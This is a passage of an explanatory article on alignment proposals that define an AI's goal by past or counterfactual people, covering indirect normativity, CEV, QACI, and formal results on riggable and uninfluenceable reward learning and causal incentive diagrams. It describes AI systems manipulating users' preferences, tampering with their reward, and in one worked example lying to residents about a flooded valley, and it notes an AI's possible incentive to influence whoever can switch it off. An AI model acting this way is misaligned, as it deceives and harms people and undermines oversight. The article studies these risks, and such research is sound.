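# Goals Defined by Past or Hypothetical People, and What They Leave Out: Manipulation of the Living

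## What does it mean to define an AI's goal by past or hypothetical people?

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, must decide whose wants count and at what time. The obvious choice is the people alive while the system runs. Some theoretical proposals instead define an advanced AI's goal by the wants of people it cannot influence, either people as they were at some past date or people as they would have been if nobody had ever switched the AI on.

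These proposals belong to an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as the attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The designers specify a method for finding out what is good, rather than a list of what is good, and the method relies on somebody's judgment.

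The *defining people* are the past or hypothetical people whose values fix the AI's goal. The *living people* are those who exist while the AI acts. One person can be both. For example, if the designers recorded a woman's mind last year and she has changed since, her recorded self is a defining person and her present self is a living one.

### Preferences that the AI can change

Someone might prefer a recording to the woman herself because an AI that has to satisfy people's preferences can succeed in two ways. It can change the world to fit the preferences, or change the preferences to fit the world. The instruction does not favour either, and changing the preferences may be easier.

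*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives several small examples. In one, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than steadily encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly, feel fine about it and endorse what the assistant did, though the outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

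In their other example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure to them at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If an AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the AI's best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already have an objective much like this one, because each click is valued by the user's preferences at that moment.

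It is hard to design an AI that asks people what they want without influencing their wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that people often form a preference while answering the question. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but not when they heard its mortality rate, though the probabilities were identical. An AI that chooses how to ask can therefore influence the answer, and if it knows its user well, the effect could build up over months. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that writes its own objectives into its users' preferences through long interaction while appearing only to serve them.

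The problem is most serious when an AI learns its goal from people while pursuing that goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, point out that human feedback then becomes something the AI can optimise. By manipulating the human, it can change the standard used to measure its own success.

### One envelope, three goals

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an envelope. It contains a slip of paper with a reward function, the rule by which the AI scores outcomes, and the AI must maximise whatever reward the slip specifies. The remedy depends on when somebody writes the slip.

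Suppose an AI must maximise the reward that somebody *will* write in an hour's time. The AI can write the reward itself and make it trivially easy to obtain. If it can't do that, it may be able to flatter or pressure the writer into doing so. This is a *live goal*, meaning that its content comes from what living people want or approve of when the AI acts, or later.

Now suppose the AI must maximise the reward that somebody wrote down an hour ago. It can still burn the slip or forge another, but neither act changes what the person wrote. Burning the slip would only destroy the AI's best evidence about its own goal. This is a *snapshot goal*, one defined by people's values as they were at a fixed past date.

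In the remaining version, the AI must maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the AI on. Armstrong and colleagues note that the AI can still write its own message, but that it would learn nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been in the envelope. This is a *counterfactual goal*, one whose content comes from what people would have valued or said in a world that the AI did not affect.

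Snapshot and counterfactual goals are both what Armstrong and colleagues call *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the AI's goal depends only on facts its actions cannot change. They add the condition that the AI actually obeys the instruction as given. Getting a real system to do so is a separate engineering problem.

One difference between a snapshot and a counterfactual is how they treat changes of mind. If the writer of the hour-old slip changes her mind, the snapshot ignores it, while the counterfactual includes it provided she would also have changed her mind in the world without the AI. But the counterfactual requires the AI to work out what would have happened in a world nobody can visit, whereas the old slip existed and may have left traces.

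Both kinds of goal also give designers less flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the AI runs, the AI will almost certainly be able to push that process in a direction that suits the AI. Designers who want an uninfluenceable goal must therefore define many things rigorously in advance, including what words such as "asking" and "parent" refer to if the goal depends on asking a parent.

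### Three proposals

An envelope holds one slip of paper from one writer. The serious proposals try to replace that slip with something that could capture everything people care about, and they differ mainly in whom they choose to define the goal.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to specify an AI's goal with mathematical precision, using the verdict of a single hypothetical person. The definition combines a mathematical description of one particular human brain, which the designers would derive from brain-imaging data, with a description of a computer with unlimited power. The emulated person can use the computer for as long as they need to think about what matters, and then delivers a verdict that fixes the AI's goal. In the forum discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano suggested that the person would probably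 begin by making their surroundings extremely pleasant. They might then create a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

Nobody has to run the program. A participant in the same discussion explained that the AI only needs to reason about what it would probably output. The people who define the goal are the emulated person and anyone that person brings in, and the AI cannot influence them because they are part of a mathematical definition. The output of a fully specified program is a fact like the thousandth digit of pi. An AI can discover it or get it wrong, but cannot change it.

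Christiano did not recommend implementing his proposal, which he called inadequate as a solution to the control of AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats. One commenter asked what happens when humans modify themselves so much that a brain scan from today no longer resembles them, a worry that applies to every goal with a fixed starting point. The reply was that the hypothetical person could simulate such minds too, but the commenter suspected that the goal would still become increasingly obsolete if the AI mostly reasoned about those simulations and never ran them.

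Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a proposal from 2022, replace the brain scan with one day in the life of a real user. The day goes as follows:

1. The AI generates a large file of random text, the "question", and sends it to the user's computer.
2. The user reads it, thinks for a day, and sends back a file with an answer. Until that file arrives, the AI's code keeps it from doing anything else.
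3. The AI then starts to pursue a goal that depends on what the user *would have* answered if the file had contained a different question.

The random text is only a placeholder that marks the point in history where the AI is to imagine some other text. One imagined question might ask for a utility function, a formal scoring of outcomes, that represents human values. The imagined answer becomes the next imagined question, with a request to improve on it, and this repeats until an answer opens with an agreed phrase that signals the work is done.

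The AI's goal here is defined by the answers the user would have given, during that single day, to all the questions they were never actually asked. Because the day was over before the AI began to pursue anything, the AI gains nothing by influencing the user afterwards. It has reason to guess the answers as accurately as its resources allow, and none to distort them. Leake adds that the scheme locks in the user's values, and considers this desirable in itself.

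Others regard locking in as a danger. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on a model of his initial preferences. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. The comparison is not quite fair to Leake, because QACI fixes a person who can reflect rather than a set of opinions, and a long chain of questions could end by rejecting much of what the user believed that morning. Still, all the reflecting is done by the same person, as they were on that day.

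The oldest of the three proposals, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), would have a very powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were "more the people we wished we were". Extrapolating a wish here means correcting it in the way the person would want. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B, so his extrapolated volition is to get box B. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where people's corrected wishes agree and holds back where they diverge.

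Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives two reasons against the simpler goal of having the AI forecast what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that now. First, the AI itself would affect what people come to think. Second, even if the AI did nothing, people might accidentally ruin their own judgement while trying to modify their brains. The second reason also applies to a plain counterfactual goal, because removing the AI from the scenario leaves every other bad influence in it. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore specifies the kinds of change that count, such as learning true facts, instead of simply letting history run.

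In coherent extrapolated volition, the people who define the AI's goal are, in Yudkowsky's words, "humanity's billions as they exist today". Whether that makes it a snapshot goal depends on how one reads "today". Yudkowsky also wrote that the extrapolated volition may change as humanity makes more decisions, and that where the future is unpredictable the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. On that reading the goal is partly live, and an AI that could influence those decisions could influence its own goal. Coherent extrapolated volition becomes a snapshot goal only if its designers fix the base as everyone alive on a certain day, with the minds they had that day, and extrapolate from there. Nothing the AI does to those people afterwards would then change the base.

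On this reading, all three proposals work only if the AI cannot influence the computation that defines its goal through a model of itself inside that computation. It might gain such influence if the hypothetical person simulated the AI and reacted to what it did. This condition is disputed. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter feared that the AI could steer the hypothetical person towards a goal that is easy to maximise. Another answered that the person's program should take no input and should never run the AI, but Christiano meant to leave the program free to simulate it.

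### Definition and content

The discussion so far has covered how to define a goal: whose values count, as of when, and by what procedure. The content of the resulting goal is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse.

An AI could be instructed to pursue whatever goal was written on a slip of paper in an envelope an hour ago. The slip could specify a reward for the number of postage stamps in the world, or for people who think for themselves and run their own lives. The AI's instruction has the same wording in both cases, and both goals are uninfluenceable, since nothing the AI does can change what was written. Yet the two AIs would treat the people around them very differently, only because the content of the slips differs.

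All three proposals deliberately leave most of the goal's content unspecified. Christiano's definition leaves it to the emulated person's verdict, and Leake's to the last answer in the chain. Yudkowsky considered writing a bill of rights into the starting design but decided against it. He guessed that the system humanity chose to replace that design with would contain one, but he did not trust himself to draft it ("I am not that wise") and expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. A good argument for this restraint is that a designer's mistake in an uninfluenceable goal may be very hard to correct later. The restraint also means that any protection for living people has to come from the procedure itself.

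With a snapshot or counterfactual goal, the AI doesn't stand to gain by changing the people who define the goal. The definition doesn't settle how the AI will treat anyone else. Suppose the designers recorded a woman's mind last year and defined the goal by that recording. The AI has no reason to change the recorded mind, but the woman as she is now is one more inhabitant of the world it acts on. She matters to the AI only as far as the content of the goal makes her matter, either directly or as a means to something else. The defining people may well have cared about people like her, but whether their caring would carry over to the AI is a separate question.

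The original danger was manipulation, meaning influence on a person's beliefs, wants or choices that bypasses or subverts their own judgement. Alice and Bob were living people, and being manipulated was bad for them even apart from corrupting the AI's goal. A snapshot or counterfactual definition prevents that corruption, but what would such a goal give the AI reason to do to Alice and Bob?

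## How does such a goal remove the reason to influence the people who define it?

A snapshot or counterfactual definition removes one particular reason for an AI to influence people, so what the AI is still free to do to Alice and Bob depends on which reason is removed. Armstrong and colleagues worked this out mathematically, using the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice. Other researchers have made the same point with diagrams of cause and effect, which also make it easier to see what the mathematics leaves out.

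### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In the formal model, the AI (the "agent") takes a fixed number of actions, $n$, and makes an observation after each. The full record is a history, $h_n = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots a_n o_n$. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, $\pi$, and its observations come from an environment, $\mu$. It doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a prior, $\xi$, that gives each possible environment a probability.

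A reward function, $R$, gives a score to every complete history. Most agents in this field have one reward function from the start. Here the agent has to find out which reward function is the right one, and it does so by a *reward-learning process*, $\rho$, which is a probability distribution over reward functions given the history:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

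$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The history affects the inner sum in two ways. It determines the score under each reward function, $R(h_n)$, which the designers want the agent to make high. It also affects each reward function's probability, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. Because the agent's actions are part of the history, the agent can also increase its total by raising the probability of a reward function that gives high scores.

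The child in the example is choosing between banking and medicine. The child can ask one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker's reward function, $R_B$, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1. Each parent will answer either "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible environments. Whether the child can cheat depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

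### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Choosing whom to ask is then the same as choosing a career, and the child will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *riggable*.

Their exact definition uses an average. After any complete history, take the reward functions that are still possible and weight each by its probability, $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected value of that average. That is, for any history so far, $h_m$, the sum

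$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

comes out the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is riggable. In the child's case, asking the mother gives $R_B$ and asking the father gives $R_D$, so the sum plainly depends on the policy.

An agent will give up reward to rig its goal. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker is better than 1 point as a doctor. Yet a child already set on either career would do better to ask the father and keep the point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. They also show that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make this mistake.

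Now suppose the child thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is $\frac{1}{2}R_B + \frac{1}{2}R_D$, so the process is unriggable. But the child still has some influence, because if the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask determines the child's career, although the child can't tell in advance which career that will be.

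An *uninfluenceable* process excludes this kind of influence too. Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule, $\eta$, that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

$\eta$ is like a table that lists the right goal for each way the world might be. The history still affects what the agent believes its goal is, but only by providing evidence about which row applies.

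No such table exists for the child who thinks all four pairs equally likely. If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the child becomes certain of $R_B$ without learning what the father would say. So the table must list $R_B$ for the world in which the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor". But if the child asks the father in that same world, he says "doctor" and the child becomes certain of $R_D$, so the table must also list $R_D$, and it can't list both with certainty.

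If the child instead knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the table lists $R_B$ for the world where both say "banker" and $R_D$ for the world where both say "doctor". Asking either parent reveals which world the child is in. All of these cases use the same learning process and differ only in the prior.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The proof substitutes the table into the sum above and adds up over histories, which leaves

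$$\sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$$

The agent's policy doesn't affect what it should expect to learn about its goal. Similarly, a doctor can choose which test to run, but the choice doesn't change, on average, how likely the patient is to be ill. An agent that only investigates its goal therefore can't expect to make an easier goal more likely by choosing how to investigate.

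An unriggable process can still be open to influence, and Armstrong and colleagues show why this matters with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards but not the sides. The odds of each reward stay at one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still has a reason to swap, because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

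They do prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can enlarge the set of possible environments and construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes then have the same optimal behaviour, so the chess player with the uninfluenceable version would still swap the rewards and lose. The constructed process can also produce goals that nobody holds. For the child who knows nothing about the parents, the table lists $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$ as the goal in the world where both parents say "banker". This goal gives negative weight to success as a doctor, which neither parent recommended.

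### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

Designers don't have to hope that their learning process happens to be uninfluenceable, because Armstrong and colleagues give a recipe that converts any process into one that is. Choose a default policy, $\pi$, in advance. For each environment, work out which histories the default policy would have produced, and apply the original learning process to those:

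$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The left-hand side is a table of the required kind. It depends on the environment and the default policy, not on what the agent actually does. If the default is to ask the mother, the right career for the child is whichever one the mother would name if asked. The child may still talk to the father, but only for clues about the mother's opinion.

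The envelope whose contents somebody would have written had the AI stayed off is a special case of this, with "stay off" as the default policy. The choice of default matters a good deal. The parents, unlike the envelope's writer, speak only when asked, so if the child's default were to ask nobody, the child's goal would remain an even mixture of the two careers whatever the parents thought. If the default has the agent ask more questions, the agent learns more, but its questions also shape the imagined answers.

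Armstrong and colleagues tested the recipe in a small gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A pile of money lies one step north of the starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money earns 10 under $R_B$, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under $R_D$, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that has asked neither parent still gives equal weight to the two reward functions.

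They compared a standard agent, which used the original learning process, with a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to walk to the mother. Both learned by trial and error, over 1,000 runs for each setup. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned. By stipulation, the mother's answer is the correct goal.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
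|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal chance | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent can predict her answer just as well, but its goal becomes banking only after it asks her, so it takes four extra moves to get an answer that gives it no new information.

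When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them, while the counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope. Until the standard agent asks, its goal still gives banking half the weight, so it takes the money and counts a reward of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for one move). By the correct goal it scores −0.1, because the money is worth nothing and it still loses 0.1 for the move.

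With all four pairs equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It does well when the parents agree, but when they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and gets 5.0.

These numbers illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Armstrong and colleagues judged both agents by the goal that the counterfactual agent was built to pursue. If they had made the father the authority, the standard agent's choice in the third case would have been correct. The other two failures don't depend on which parent is the authority. Taking the money is wrong when both parents say "doctor", and a pointless walk to the mother reduces the reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

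### The same idea as a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such incentives from a *causal influence diagram*, without calculating any policy. The diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

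The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. An arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from the opinions to the clicks. The designers want the system to use the direct route. But it might also show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

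The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if changing $X$ is a means for it to affect its utility. Formally, this holds if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides. The term $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision, $d$, while everything else stayed as it was. For the recommender, this is the number of clicks on the posts it actually shows, from a user whose opinions were formed by different posts. If that number would differ from the actual number of clicks, the system's influence on opinions affects its utility.

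One can check for this by looking for a path. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to the utility:

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U$$

One direction of the proof is short. If no chain leads from the decision to $X$, the agent can't change $X$. If no chain leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect the score, so the expected difference is zero in both cases. The other direction shows only that some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram would create the incentive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that such diagrams can prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present.

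To protect the user's opinions, Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, instead of real clicks. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it tries to show content that the original user would have liked. If the designers train the model on people who have just read a long series of posts, however, its predictions will include the effect of those posts, and the reward will again depend on changes in opinion without anyone noticing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

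The frozen model is a small snapshot goal, and the diagram shows that it relies on two separate breaks in the path. First, the agent can't influence the original preferences that affect the reward, so the definition of the goal is protected. Second, the user's present opinions, which the agent can influence, no longer affect the reward directly. They could still affect it through routes that the designers left out of the diagram. For instance, if users' opinions affect which other people join the platform, and the reward counts those people too, the agent could again affect its reward by changing opinions.

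Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, connect this test to the ordinary idea of acting for a reason. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with some other action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Consider a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the fire. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is identical to the test for an instrumental control incentive. So if researchers show that an AI has no such incentive to change somebody's values, they show that it would not change them on purpose, in this sense. It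 could still change them as a side effect, just as the man destroys the car.

### What the agent still wants to know

An agent that can't change its goal may still be uncertain what the goal is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study this in a gridworld where the intended task is to collect diamonds. The agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user will correct it if the agent visits them. Two switches also let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. A standard agent makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

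They describe two uninfluenceable alternatives. A "direct learning" agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. It visits the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. A counterfactual agent predicts what the reward function would have become under a safe default policy, which here means going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that reward function and collect diamonds.

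Direct learning requires the designers to assume how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes and so can't learn the connection from data. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent can learn how people respond, provided they would respond the same way in the default world, but it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made in that world.

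For both designs, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that the agent's only remaining reason to influence the source of its goal is to make that source more informative. This needs three assumptions, which for the counterfactual agent are as follows:

- The agent's current reward function has no effect on the world except through the agent's own actions. If other people could read it, the agent might have reason to change it in order to appear cooperative.
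- The reward function carries no information about how the rest of the world works.
- The reward at any time depends on the state of the world, and not on what the reward function has since become.

Wanting more information is mostly good in an AI trying to find out what people want, but the AI might also forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The interrogation would not change the user's original wishes.

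### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, bring these designs under one definition. They divide the world into a robust part, $S$, and a "delicate" part, $Z$, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to specify a good reward for $Z$, and deliberate influence can easily damage it. The agent should pursue reward without using $Z$ as a means to it.

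A *path-specific objective* scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward along approved arrows. The designers choose a default action, $\bar{a}$, and a reduced diagram, $G'$, in which no path leads from the agent's action to $Z$. The score of an action $a$ is then

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar{a}}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar{a}; \mathcal{U}, \epsilon)$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_{G'}$ is the difference that taking $a$ instead of $\bar{a}$ makes to the total reward, counting only effects that travel through $G'$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $\epsilon$ for the part played by chance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, this equals $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},a}(\epsilon)$. In words, it is the reward that would follow from $a$ if $Z$ had developed as it would have under the default action.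 An agent that maximises this has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

To calculate the score, designers need a value to fill in for $Z$ at each later time. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one:

- With a *policy baseline*, they simulate how $Z$ would develop if the agent followed some trusted default policy, $\bar{\pi}$, and use the result: $\bar{z} \sim p_{\bar{\pi}}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$. This is the most principled method, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
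- With a *state baseline*, they write down a rule for how $Z$ usually changes by itself: $\bar{z} \sim \hat{p}(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$. This needs no default policy, only knowledge of the normal course of change.
- With a *fixed state*, they record $Z$ once and assume that it stays the same: $\bar{z} = z_t$. This works best when little would have changed anyway.

The frozen preference model uses a fixed state, and the counterfactual construction uses a policy baseline. Choosing between a snapshot goal and a counterfactual goal therefore partly means choosing which of these to use.

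Whichever method the designers use, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. Experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects more than one step ahead, so designers need further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than in the real world. If the resulting estimate is poor, the agent would still have no reason to manipulate the real person, but its goal would be based on a wrong picture of that person.

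### Which influence the proofs rule out

If an agent actually maximises the objective its designers specified, these results rule out its getting an easier goal by influencing the people who define it. They hold however capable the agent is, because greater capability doesn't help it change what the definition depends on. This is an advantage over locks and encryption, which a sufficiently capable agent might get around.

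The guarantee covers the goal's definition, but not the machinery an actual AI uses to store and apply it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the agent should use its current learning process to evaluate future plans, because otherwise it could have reason to tamper with the mechanism that takes in people's corrections. The graphical results also don't compare the strength of different incentives, and they require the designers to know which things cause which. Everitt, Carey and colleagues concede that their diagrams don't handle causal relationships that change over time well.

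The table $\eta$ may also have nothing to list, because few people have settled views on how the universe should look in a million years, even if they have a definite preference about tonight's dinner. What they would eventually conclude depends on how they think it over, so a brain scan does not contain a ready-made conclusion. The designers have to choose a process of reflection and define the goal by its result, and the mathematics does not determine which process to choose.

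*MONA* (2025) applies the graphical test to tasks with many steps. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, while an agent trained by its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. Those rewards include an approval score, so the agent still has reason to bring about whatever earns approval now. An uninfluenceable definition, by contrast, leaves the agent no way to affect the source of its goal.

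*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the two established remedies for reward tampering: judging future outcomes by the current reward function or by a counterfactual one. It also argues more broadly that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify any human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. The graphical test supports only the weaker conclusion that such an incentive is possible wherever a path runs through the humans' decisions. The point still matters for snapshot goals, because an AI may be unable to influence the people who wrote its goal but still able to influence the people who can switch it off.

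Kanwal and Tran instead limit influence itself, whatever its cause. They compare how a person's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy. The AI must keep each shift below a maximum, $\delta_{\max}$, and the cumulative influence within a budget, $B$. These limits could restrain an AI that changes people without having any reason to, which a path-cutting design does not attempt. But they apply directly to living people's preferences, so they would have to be added separately to a snapshot or counterfactual goal.

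Carroll and colleagues make the most important correction. They reject the intuition that an AI will have no incentive to influence people's preferences if its objective ignores every change in them. They use a wider definition of incentive, under which an objective encourages influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the AI done nothing. It doesn't matter whether the change is useful to the AI or merely accompanies something useful. (They also use "uninfluenceable" differently, for a situation in which no policy of the AI can change how the person's preferences develop.)

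In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences. A counterfactual goal gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet.

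Carroll and colleagues accept that fixing the initial preferences removes the direct incentive to change them, so their example doesn't contradict the theorem of Armstrong and colleagues. In the example, the assistant gives Derek the life he originally wanted, and living it turns him into someone who can't stand it. The assistant has not altered his original preferences and would gain nothing by trying.

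## Why does removing that reason leave living people unprotected?

Derek's wishes at least appeared in his assistant's goal, even if they were wishes he had outgrown. With a snapshot or counterfactual goal, the people living around the AI may not appear in the goal at all. The argument that this leaves them unprotected has four steps:

1. The AI's score depends on the values of the defining people and on how the world turns out.
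2. The minds of living people affect that score only if the goal's content mentions them, or if they help or hinder something that it does mention.
3. If the content doesn't mention them, every state of their minds scores the same, as long as the rest of the world stays the same.
4. Any gain elsewhere, however small, therefore decides how the AI treats them.

### Where living people drop out

The formula by which Armstrong and colleagues value a policy shows where living people come in. Split the outcome that it scores into the state of their minds, $m$, and everything else, $y$, and write $\theta$ for the values that fix the goal. The score under a live goal then has the form

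$$R_{\theta(m)}(m, y)$$

Their minds appear twice, once in selecting the reward function and once among the things it scores. A snapshot or counterfactual goal has the form

$$R_{\theta_0}(m, y)$$

where no action can change $\theta_0$. The designers took $m$ out of the subscript on purpose, but that was also the only place where living people were certain to count. The remaining $m$ matters only if the reward function uses it, and a function that rewards postage stamps does not. Defining people with rich values would presumably want it to matter, but nothing in the form of the definition makes sure of that.

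If the reward function ignores $m$, the objective is *indifferent* to people's minds. It scores any two mental states equally, so the AI has no reason to prefer or protect either one.

People's states of mind can still matter to the AI as a means to its goal. If the goal requires a bridge, the AI has reason to keep the bridge's engineers well informed about steel, and the same sort of reason to misinform an inspector who might stop the work. What people believe affects what they do, so $y$ rarely stays fixed when $m$ changes. The AI ranks states of mind entirely by their effects on $y$, which helps living people only where their interests coincide with the plan.

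### A worked example

Suppose an AI manages a region's water and has the live goal of satisfying the residents. It can score 100 by supplying them with water without changing their expectations, or 120 by wearing down their expectations until they are delighted with a trickle. It chooses the second option for the higher score.

A snapshot goal scores the water supply by the residents' values from last year. If an AI with this goal wears down today's residents, the score stays at 100, because it still depends on last year's values, which favor full taps. If the effort takes any resources away from the water supply, the score falls. The AI therefore gains nothing from reshaping people as such.

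But the plan also includes a new reservoir, which would open a year sooner if nobody objected. The residents will object if they learn that it will flood a valley. If the AI tells them the valley will stay dry, they won't object, and the early opening will raise the score from 100 to 101. The goal covers only water, so the AI lies to them. Some of them might lose their homes as a result, but that wouldn't lower the score.

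One point is enough because nothing in the goal counts against deceiving people. A weight on people having true beliefs, or a rule against deceiving them, could change the result, but the designers would have to add it.

The two motives differ in kind as well as size. With the live goal, changing what people want directly advances the goal, so the AI always has a reason to do it to everyone. With the snapshot goal, misleading people helps only when an obstacle depends on what they believe, so a resident whose opinion affects nothing has little to fear. But designers who know that a live goal rewards changing people's wants know where to look for manipulation, while an AI with a snapshot goal might mislead people about any subject where doing so helps, such as reservoirs, budgets or its own maintenance.

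### How far a small gain decides

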